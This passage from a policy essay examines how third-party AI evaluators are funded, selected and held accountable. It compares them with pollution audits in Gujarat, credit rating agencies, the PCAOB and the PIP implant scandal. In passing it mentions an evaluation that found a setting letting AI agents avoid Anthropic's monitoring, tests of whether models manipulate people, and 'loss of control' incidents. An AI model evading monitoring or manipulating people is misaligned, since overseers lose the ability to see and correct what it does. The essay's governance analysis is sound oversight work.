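OpenAI gave another account, telling NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their public letter. They did not say what it was, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

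Outsiders can't settle this on the public evidence. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it could not properly publish. But if their former colleagues become more guarded with METR, METR may never learn what those colleagues left out.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. It has not, and it named METR as one of four assessors on 16 November. But the rules for talking to staff are strict. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm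 it.

These rules could protect employees by making it clearer what they may say and to whom, but they are much less useful to an employee who wants to warn an evaluator without her manager finding out. An embedded evaluator needs at least one confidential channel, with a written promise from the company not to punish people who use it in good faith. Charnock and colleagues also propose that agreements preserve whistleblowing rights, so that evaluators themselves can report serious dangers to the authorities.

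OpenAI may become even more cautious. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that, in the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company over 80 incidents that the state said showed a "loss of control". Charnock and colleagues warn that courts may be able to demand documents once a developer has shared them with evaluators, so a company already in court has a reason to share fewer.

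### When evaluators think alike

Friendships and shared beliefs are the hardest ties to regulate. A close personal tie is manageable. A tester whose partner or former teammate built the system should disclose the relationship and let someone else judge that part. Shared beliefs can't be handled this way, because a tester can't step aside from her whole view of what matters in AI.

In September 2026 Bogen and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, raised the concern that AI evaluation could become an intellectual monoculture. This differs from a conflict of interest because evaluators who are all honest and financially independent could still miss the same flaw. Suppose three evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a certain flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is less than 1%. If they share the same training,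 methods and assumptions, that chance could be as high as 20%, in which case the second and third evaluators would not make the flaw any more likely to be caught.

The field is small. Four of the Charnock paper's eight authors also contributed to the AVERI paper, as did Conrad Stosz, the lead author of AEF-1. The forum essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, written by a member of the "AI Safety" community, places Apollo Research, METR and AISI in that community and argues that their work has ended up helping AI companies. Officials in the Trump administration, by contrast, distrusted evaluators from the same circles because of their links to a movement that generally favours slower AI development. These suspicions are opposite, so shared beliefs do not reliably make evaluators lenient or harsh. They are more likely to affect which questions evaluators ask. None of OpenAI's first four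 assessments concerns errors in a hospital, for example, and all four concern the alignment and monitoring of its models.

The usual objection to excluding insiders is that too much expertise would be lost. Charnock and colleagues call a blanket exclusion of people with past connections to developers impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the relevant skills. They are probably right about the technical work. A specialist in hospital safety could not have found the setting that let agents avoid Anthropic's monitoring. But choosing the questions takes less technical knowledge than running the tests, and she could have asked what happens when a patient's letter goes missing. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and have lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need an independent evaluation.

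A selector can keep the insiders and add people who think differently, provided the newcomers have a real say in what the evaluation covers. It also helps to choose evaluators whose conflicts of interest differ. Accenture has commercial reasons to judge Anthropic leniently, whereas METR depends on Anthropic for access but does not sell its products. If both found the same weakness in the same safeguard, a reader could be fairly confident in the result. But they would have to work and publish separately, because in a joint report they might negotiate away the disagreements readers most need to see.

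## Who should pay the operator and assign its work?

An evaluator's independence depends partly on how much money it would lose by reporting an unwelcome finding. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $2 million for a year's work and is 90% likely to renew the contract. The evaluator finds a serious flaw and expects that reporting it would cut the chance of renewal to 50%. Reporting then has an expected cost of 40% of $2 million, or $0.8 million. This counts the whole fee as a loss, which is roughly right if the evaluator can't quickly find other work for its staff. Leaving the flaw out carries a 5% chance that somebody will discover the omission and impose a $5 million penalty, an expected cost of $0.25 million. The evaluator can therefore expect to be about $0.55 million better off if it doesn't report the flaw.

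To make reporting the flaw more profitable than leaving it out, a regulator would have to raise the chance of a penalty above 16%, or the penalty above $16 million, which could bankrupt a small evaluator. Many evaluators would report the flaw anyway. But those that didn't would win more renewals, and after a few years they would have more of the market.

If a third party assigns the work, an evaluator no longer risks losing the next contract by displeasing the developer. The $0.8 million falls to zero, and even the small expected penalty is enough to make honesty the better choice. But assignment doesn't give the evaluator a reason to test carefully. If careful testing costs $300,000 more than a quick job, an evaluator on a fixed fee can save that money and risk an expected penalty of at most $0.25 million. So somebody also has to check the work. If a second evaluator rechecked one assessment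 in five and caught every omission, the expected penalty for missing a flaw would be at least $1 million, and a quick job would save the evaluator money on average only if serious flaws were rare.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on such a change comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised experiment with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

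Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions in three seasons of the year and reported to the plant and the regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

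The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put a random 233 under a reformed scheme and left the other 240 as they were. Under the reform, each plant had to use an auditor the researchers had randomly assigned, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, typically about ten days later, to remeasure a random fifth of the auditor's readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

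| | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust from their boilers, but back-checks put the figure at 59%. The invented readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract the least attention. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme.

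About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off the power more than 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a reading was just over. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a severe penalty was likely.

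### What carries over to AI

The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had no comparison group of assigned auditors without a bonus. They argue that the parts need each other, because auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings if there were no back-checks, and those known for leniency would still win clients if there were no assignment. This is plausible, so a government that sets up a central pool without back-checks should not expect an 80% drop in false reports.

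The experiment also didn't test a levy, because the research team raised the money itself. It lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues accept that back-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

AI evaluations are harder to recheck than chimney emissions. Pollution has a unit and a legal limit, and a second team can measure it in the same place with the same equipment. Two AI evaluators may honestly disagree because they gave the model different tools or instructions. Paying them to agree would encourage them to copy each other's methods, in a field where many evaluators already think alike. It would be better to base an accuracy bonus on whether evaluators find flaws planted in a model, because the examiner would know the answer. A second evaluator could also rerun the first one's tests using the first one's files. This would catch invented or careless results but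 would not show that the tests were the right ones.

Random assignment also requires enough auditors who can do the same job. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, all with the same certification. But only a few groups in the world can assess whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and they need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor must first learn a client's affairs.

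The Gujarat regulator could shut down a plant that refused an audit, yet about three in ten plants filed no report in a given year. An AI developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can withhold access unless a law requires access.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit ratings have a longer record, though without random assignment. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the grades, but Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the four years between the two switches as a natural comparison.

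When only Moody's charged borrowers for ratings, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P also began charging borrowers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A change in the economy would not explain the rise, because it should have affected both agencies. S&P raised its ratings only on bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved a borrower $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

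The study shows that ratings rose when the payer changed, but it does not show that they became less accurate. S&P may have been too strict before, but it is hard to see why it would have corrected this only for the customers it had most reason to please.

Charging users does not remove the conflict of interest, because users also have a stake in the result. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants in a study of investor-paid ratings tended to favour the paying client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a bad rating. A hospital group that has already bought the referral-sorting model might prefer not to hear that it misfiles urgent letters.

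Research on competition among the agencies is less settled. Moody's and S&P dominated the business until their smaller rival Fitch increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared industries where Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly. Where Fitch's share grew more, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and the ratings became worse at predicting default. In one of their analyses, companies with a low "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a higher "investment" rating when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was large. Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency has less reason to protect its reputation when competition reduces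 the future profits from it.

They checked whether Fitch had simply expanded in industries where default was hard to predict, and found no sign of it. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the same market with a different method of allowing for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. For government bonds, the effect seems to depend on the newcomer. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, another rival, did. It also found that pressure from regulators made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win business. This evidence gives governments no good reason to expect that licensing more AI evaluators will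 by itself make their findings more accurate.

### Would AI audits fail in the same way?

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks they would. Before the 2008 crisis, banks bundled risky mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. By Scholl's account, a bank that could not get the top rating from one agency would go to a more lenient one. The government had certified these agencies, much as it would license AI verifiers. An agency that refused would have lost business immediately, while any penalty for leniency was about a decade away and too small to threaten the firm. In a more recent case Scholl cites, the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of just $745,000.

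He adds that some buyers of AI might prefer a lenient verifier that approves new features quickly, because they would bear only part of any harm. The buyer of a building, by contrast, wants strict fire rules because the building might burn down.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, defends the issuer-pays model, arguing that it gives markets a stronger and less biased signal than payment by investors or government-sponsored ratings. It points out that even among the mortgage securities of 2008, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but not that a top rating meant what investors thought it did. A hospital needs to know whether an AI model is safe enough to use, and a ranking against other models doesn't establish that.

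Supporters of licensed AI verifiers have a better reply: their penalty would be harsher. A verifier that lost its licence under Hadfield and Clark's scheme would lose all its customers, which could easily cost it more than the contract renewal in the calculation above. But the threat only works if the government would carry it out. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms, for fear of leaving too few. If only two or three verifiers could assess biological risks, a government would face similar pressure to forgive one.

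Random assignment stops evaluators from competing to please developers, but they can still compete for work and pay. Scholl discusses it as a remedy, but he goes too far in thinking it would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers innovate. In Gujarat, auditors could not win clients by being lenient, yet the most accurate ones earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate. An authority could likewise give more work to evaluators that find more planted flaws, or pay for new methods that others can use.

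### How a pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues have the most detailed plan for separating who pays from who chooses. A law would require developers to pay in advance into a pooled fund. Charges would rise with the expected work, so a company with several large models, or one that often made major changes, would pay more. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers should pay because they create the risks, profit from them and know most about them. American drug companies have similarly paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992.

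The fund administrator would collect the money and commission the evaluations, and neither developers nor evaluators would help govern it. A public body would approve its budget and fees, much as one does for the regulator of US auditors. An outside auditor would check its accounts every year.

Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting their evaluation plans. Suppose three approved evaluators bid to evaluate the referral-sorting model. One plans to test only typed letters, so the allocation committee rejects its bid as technically inadequate, whatever the price. The committee compares prices only after finding that the other two meet the requirements on method, security, expertise and staff. It could choose between them competitively or give the job to whichever is next in a published rotation. The developer could object to a bidder over a documented conflict, such as a lead who also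 works for a competitor, but not over a reputation for strictness.

The winner would receive its fee in stages, for instance after collecting the data, handing over evidence that others can inspect, and submitting the final report. To be paid, it would have to use certified evaluators and follow its plan or justify any changes. Kalkar and colleagues would not let it earn more for a favourable result or for finding more faults. They don't propose an accuracy bonus like Gujarat's, though one would be compatible with this rule because it rewards correct findings whether or not they are favourable. Instead, reviews of past work would influence who gets the next job. An evaluator that faithfully carries out a mediocre plan would still get its full fee, so the committee has to be good at judging plans.

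The fund would also keep a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, investigating incidents and retesting repairs. Neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block this spending. The reserve is the closest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks, but those were random, whereas Kalkar and colleagues would release the money in response to documented risks or gaps in the evidence. An evaluator that knows what triggers a recheck may learn to write reports that don't trigger one. The administrator should therefore also select some evaluations for rechecking at random.

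A larger worry is that evaluators would depend entirely on the administrator. They would need to please the committee instead of developers, and might propose whatever methods it was known to like. Kalkar and colleagues also place the administrator under the body that approves evaluators, though with separate governance. An evaluator might then fear that criticising the system would put both its approval and its income at risk. Separating the administrator from the approving body would cost more but would remove that fear. Publishing the committee's reasons for each award would help in either case.

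Rotation also has a drawback, because an evaluator that leaves after a year takes with it much of what it has learned about a developer's systems. Staggering the changes would help, with one evaluator staying on while another takes over.

An earlier proposal, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), would have leading developers voluntarily pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a pool. At the time, that meant about $10 million to $50 million each, or $60 million to $300 million a year from six companies. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend at least $400 million a year on their own arrangement. The industry can evidently afford a pool, but if joining is voluntary, the developer that most needs a strict evaluator can stay out.

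### Anthropic's support, and the problem of access

Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooling money to pay evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio, but for now it still chooses its own. In October 2026 it described three levels of access for evaluators, Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. METR is at the third level, where six of its employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. SecureBio is at the first, and Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after its current review.

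This may be a reasonable way to build trust, but it gives an evaluator hoping for promotion a reason to be agreeable, even if Anthropic pays it nothing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want developers to let them back in. A pooled fund would not change that unless each assignment came with a right to a stated level of access. The administrator, rather than the developer, would then decide what an evaluator needs to see, and the developer could appeal to protect genuine secrets.

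Anthropic could get some of the benefit without waiting for a law. It could sign three-year contracts that it cannot cancel over a finding, and let an outside panel choose the next evaluator. The evaluator then couldn't lose its contract for a critical report in the first year, and the panel would decide on renewal in the third.

### Trusts and public money

The other ways to fund an evaluator differ mostly in who can stop the money.

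| Source of money | Who usually chooses the evaluator | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the developer | The developer | The developer |
| Compulsory pooled fund | The administrator | The legislature |
| Company trust | The trust's rules decide | The company, once the trust runs low |
| State budget | A ministry or agency | The government of the day |
| Donations | The evaluator offers itself, and the developer decides whether to admit it | The donors |

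Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known body funded through a company trust. Facebook and Instagram users can appeal to it when Meta removes a post or leaves one up. Meta finances the board through an irrevocable trust, which began with $130 million over six years, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The trust's legal entity, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and trustees with fixed terms must agree before anyone can end one. Meta therefore can't take back the money or dismiss a member over a decision it dislikes.

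But the trust needs topping up, and Meta decides whether to do so. The board therefore becomes more dependent on Meta's goodwill as the balance falls. An AI company could avoid this by endowing an evaluator permanently, but that is expensive. Matching the board's initial funding of about $22 million a year would take an endowment of about $540 million earning 4%. A cheaper option would be a contract that obliges the company to top up the trust two or three years before it runs out.

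A trust also ties the evaluator to one company. If several developers paid into the same trust, none could cut off its funding alone, though they might all withdraw their support together. Kalkar and colleagues mention the International Accord, through which clothing brands pay, on a sliding scale, for safety programmes in their suppliers' factories. The Accord depends on brands choosing to sign it.

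State funding frees an evaluator from relying on developers' money, but a new government can cut the budget, or a minister may want reassuring results about a company in which the country has invested heavily. Mixed funding can reduce some of these risks. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution in the US, is funded jointly by the federal environmental agency and the motor industry. Separate committees review its projects without involving either funder. The funders often want opposite answers, so a study that favoured one would probably draw complaints from the other.

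Public bodies already rely on private donors. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, argues that the EU's AI Office has a mandate to enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity to do so. It lists a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, a research non-profit, for tests of whether models manipulate people. The AI Office's consortium is to use these tests. This is a sensible way to fill a gap before a deadline, but it leaves part of a public authority's work dependent on donors who can stop paying whenever they like.

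### Do donors create their own dependence?

METR shows that an evaluator can raise large sums from donations. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is more than the larger of the two figures in Koivula and Tlaie for a single developer's contribution. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include large American foundations, wealthy individuals, pooled charitable funds and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office.

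METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. It now refuses all donations from employees of frontier developers, according to METR's *Why donate?*. But it still receives a significant amount of free model use from the companies. A pooled fund could buy this at the normal price, so that no evaluator owed a developer a favour.

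Funding by donation has not prevented doubts about METR's independence. The Argentine outlet El Destape reports in *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. It also reports that some of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism.

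A donor who owns part of a developer might benefit from a lenient report. Credit ratings provide some evidence that this kind of tie matters. From 2001 to 2010, two investment companies together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to important companies in which these two shareholders had also invested. Donors don't own a non-profit, so their influence may be weaker, but a selector should still ask whether any large donor has a stake in a company that the evaluator assesses.

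Donors who mainly fear a catastrophe create the opposite incentive. Suppose an evaluator has a $10 million grant, and a long run of reassuring findings would cut its chance of renewal from 90% to 80% because the donor would think the problem less urgent. Those findings would cost the evaluator an expected $1 million, more than the unwelcome report would under the developer's contract. The evaluator could protect its grant without exaggerating, by continuing to choose topics on which alarming results are likely. Donors also decide which subjects get studied, and someone who gives money to prevent a loss of control over AI is unlikely to pay for a study of misfiled referral letters.

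The danger is greatest when one donor provides most of the money. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and runs a well-known mathematics benchmark, received a $22.7 million grant from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. The same donor had given it $8.5 million the year before. METR is better protected because it has more supporters, though donors who share a view of AI might well stop giving at the same time.

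A selector can ask how much each large donor gives, when the grant ends and whether the donor has any say over topics. It could also cap any one donor's share of income, for example at a fifth, but a cap that strict would exclude many new organisations, which usually begin with one or two backers. A better safeguard is to pay for different work from different sources. A pooled fund can pay for the assessments that a law requires, including routine ones, and donors can pay for research that regulators have not thought to commission.

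## To whom should the operator answer, and who can remove it?

A donor or a fund can punish an evaluator by stopping its money, but this is a crude form of control because it can cut off good work as easily as bad. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability more demandingly. Somebody must have the right to hold an operator to agreed standards, enough information to judge whether it met them, and the ability to impose sanctions if it did not.

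Accountability breaks down when the people who have information about an evaluator's work lack the power to act on it. A hospital group may discover that an evaluator never tested the handwritten referral letters it had promised to test, but can do little except complain. A minister may have the power to withdraw the evaluator's approval but never see the test files. Kalkar and colleagues cite a real case from Michigan, where the unemployment agency relied on a contractor for data about its automated system. The state's auditor general had the right to audit the agency, but the agency delayed the audits by failing to supply complete and credible data on time.

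Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability, which works after the fact, from checks and balances, which stop an action until somebody else agrees to it. Requiring a second signature before a report is published is a check, while reviewing last year's reports is a form of accountability. Such a review prevents harm only if the evaluator expects it and takes more care. An overseer should want both the second signature and the later review when a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

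### Who is entitled to judge?

People who call a body unaccountable often disagree about whom it should answer to. In Grant and Keohane's delegation model, a body answers to those who gave it its powers, while in their participation model it answers to those its decisions affect. The World Bank answers to the governments that fund it, and its critics complain that it does not answer to the poor. An AI evaluator could similarly satisfy the ministry that approved it while ignoring the patients its decisions affect.

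A workable compromise is to let affected people start a review but not decide it. If patients could dismiss an evaluator by vote, the evaluator might avoid unpopular findings, and the same danger exists if ministers can dismiss it. The evaluator should therefore be a trustee rather than an agent. An agent is supposed to do what its principal wants, while a trustee, such as a judge, has duties and may have to disappoint whoever appointed it. An evaluator should be removed only for breaching its duties, for example by hiding a conflict of interest or reporting tests it never ran, and never for the content of an honest finding.

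Most AI evaluators today have no delegated powers. They answer mainly to funders, clients, peers and the public, who can damage an evaluator's reputation but cannot order anyone to open their records.

### What each instrument can catch

| Instrument | What it detects or does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Expose weak reasoning and disagreement between evaluators | The evidence is secret, or nobody qualified reads them |
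| Inspection of past work | Finds tests that the evaluator skipped, misread or did not record | The evaluator learns which jobs inspectors will choose |
| Appeals | Correct errors that harm whoever appeals | The error suits everyone who has the right to appeal |
| Liability | Compensates victims of negligence and brings documents into court | Harm is hard to trace, or the law grants immunity |
| Suspension | Stops new work while the evaluator repairs a fault | Clients have nowhere else to go |
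| Loss of approval | Removes an evaluator that cannot or will not improve | The authority cannot manage without it |

Developers have little reason to appeal an audit that wrongly favours them. For example, a developer will contest a finding that its model misfiles urgent letters, but not a report that overlooked the problem. Hospitals and patient groups should therefore be able to ask for a review too.

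Publication will probably reveal less than people expect. Kalkar and colleagues would send the full record of an evaluation to the evaluated company and the body that approves evaluators. A regulator or court would also get it if the company had to correct something. A hospital would get the findings about its own use of the model, and the public would get only a short summary. This would protect trade secrets, but few outsiders could check the evaluation's reasoning, so inspectors would have to check it.

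Kalkar and colleagues report that the federal discussion draft of June 2026 would have protected approved evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Some protection is sensible, because one large claim could bankrupt a small non-profit. But the draft would have removed the courts as a check on ordinary carelessness, which is probably much more common than wilful misconduct. Compulsory insurance with a cap on damages would keep some of that check.

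### How American auditors answer to the PCAOB

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the firms that audit public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards.

The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation. It is not a government agency under the U.S. Code's *Commission rules and enforcement* provisions, so it can pay salaries close to private-sector levels. The SEC, the federal regulator of securities markets, appoints its five full-time members for five-year terms. Exactly two must be current or former certified accountants, so the profession is represented without holding a majority. Members may not take money from accounting firms, apart from fixed retirement payments.

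Public companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee. The U.S. Code's *Accounting standards* provisions divide the companies' share by market value, so a company that makes up 1% of the total value pays 1% of that share. According to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026), the companies' share for 2026 is $280.3 million, so that company would pay about $2.8 million. The fee is the same whether or not inspectors criticise the company's auditor. Fines go to scholarships for accounting students, so the PCAOB has no financial reason to punish more firms.

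Inspectors visit a firm every year if it audits more than 100 companies, and otherwise usually at least once every three years. They read the working papers from some of its completed audits and interview the staff. They choose most of these audits by risk and the rest at random, as PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* explains, and the firm has no say in the choice.

It makes sense to inspect some evaluations that look risky and some that don't, because the inspector may misjudge the risk. Suppose an AI evaluator completes 20 evaluations in a year, two of them badly flawed, and an inspector has time to check four. Choosing all four at random gives a 37% chance of catching at least one flawed evaluation. Now suppose the inspector labels eight of the 20 as risky and chooses all four from that group. The chance rises to 79% if both flawed evaluations are among the eight, but falls to zero if both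 are among the other twelve. Choosing two from each group gives a 46% chance in the first case and 32% in the second.

Inspectors' plans have leaked at least once. The accounting firm KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, which let it revise the files before the inspections. A KPMG partner reported this internally in 2017, and in 2019 the firm agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leak and over cheating in training exams. An AI overseer will recruit from the few organisations it inspects, so it should expect people to try to obtain its inspection plans.

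Even honest inspectors can miss problems. Under the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors do not try to find every deficiency, and they have no direct access to the audited company's managers or books. An inspector who saw only an AI evaluator's files would similarly have trouble noticing what the developer had kept from the evaluator.

The PCAOB also seems to be moving away from inspecting individual audit files. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that its chairman wants inspectors to look more at firms' systems of quality control. AI overseers should hesitate to copy this, because an evaluator can follow good procedures and still use an invalid test.

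### Secret penalties, and an overseer under pressure

The PCAOB can fine or censure a firm, restrict its work, suspend or revoke its registration, and bar individuals from the profession. The U.S. Code's *Additional disclosure* pages limit suspensions, bars and the largest fines to cases of intentional conduct, reckless conduct or repeated negligence.

These penalties often take effect late. Hearings are normally private. If the firm asks the SEC to review a penalty, the penalty is suspended during the review, and the PCAOB cannot announce it without the SEC's permission, according to PCAOB's *Enforcement Actions*. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) reports that the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said firms try to "slow roll" cases so that nobody hears of them for several years. Criticisms of a firm's quality control also stay private if the firm fixes the problem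 within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but it also means their clients don't find out about them.

Delays like these would be worse in AI. If a leading developer releases a model every two months, it would release about 18 during a three-year delay, and a discredited evaluator might have assessed all of them. An AI overseer could at least disclose that a serious case exists once it has heard the evaluator's first reply.

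Under the U.S. Code's *Commission oversight of the Board* provisions, the SEC approves the PCAOB's rules, can change or cancel its penalties, and can take away its enforcement duties. It can also remove PCAOB members. Congress required good cause for removal, but the Supreme Court struck down that requirement in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) because the SEC's commissioners were also protected from dismissal, which left two layers of protection between PCAOB members and the president.

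In January 2026 the SEC used several of these powers. It cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4% and its chairman's pay by 52%. Eight days later it named a new chairman and three other members, keeping only one existing member. The new chairman had spent 40 years at the accounting firm EY before retiring in 2019, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). In March the SEC began hiring for its own group to investigate auditors, which might take over much of the PCAOB's enforcement, according to National Law Review. In August, Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026) reported that the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

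The PCAOB still pursues enforcement, and in November it set up five specialist units for it (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). The SEC also reasonably argues that a body with so much authority over private firms needs a check on the burdens it imposes. But the PCAOB now answers firmly to the government that gave it its powers and, if the office closes, will answer less clearly to the investors it exists to protect. A government that disliked strict oversight could weaken it through budgets and appointments without disputing a finding. An AI overseer would be somewhat safer with a budget fixed for several years, members whose terms end in different years, and a rule that the government must publish its reasons for removing anyone.

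### An operator that many states oversee

Sharing the overseer's job among states makes it harder for one government to do this. When the bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out who owed what to whom, partly because financial firms identified the same company in different ways. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a Swiss non-profit, now runs a system that gives each company or other legal entity its own 20-character code. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, founded GLEIF in 2014.

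GLEIF accredits several dozen organisations, which issue the codes. Companies pay these issuers, which pass part of the fee to GLEIF. GLEIF checks the issuers' data, publishes regular reports on the data's quality, and lets anyone challenge an entry. A committee of more than 60 public authorities from about 50 countries oversees GLEIF in the public interest.

No single government can capture such an operator by replacing a few people. But a committee of that size is slow because it normally has to reach consensus, and a failing operator could benefit from the delay. GLEIF also has an easier job than an AI evaluator. States seldom have a reason to dispute a company's registered address, but they could easily dispute whether a model is dangerous.

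The codes are portable, which is the system's most useful feature for AI. A company can move its code to another issuer, and if an issuer loses its accreditation, others can take over its codes. GLEIF can therefore remove an issuer without leaving that issuer's customers with no one to maintain their codes.

### The certifier that did not look at the implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to about 300,000 women worldwide and secretly filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body (an organisation that an EU state designates to assess products), had certified PIP's quality system since 1997. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected its business records or had the implants examined. PIP knew when the inspectors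 were coming and hid the evidence.

Others had some evidence of problems at PIP. American regulators inspected its factory in 2000 and sent the company a warning letter about how it made a different type of implant. French regulators received a growing number of reports of ruptured implants in the late 2000s. In March 2010 they inspected the factory themselves, found the unapproved silicone, and suspended sales within weeks.

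The German authorities oversaw the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, but not the factory, and they did not uncover the fraud. TÜV Rheinland kept its designation. So the French had the information and could stop the product, Germany had the power to discipline the certifier, and the women had neither the information nor the power until it was too late.

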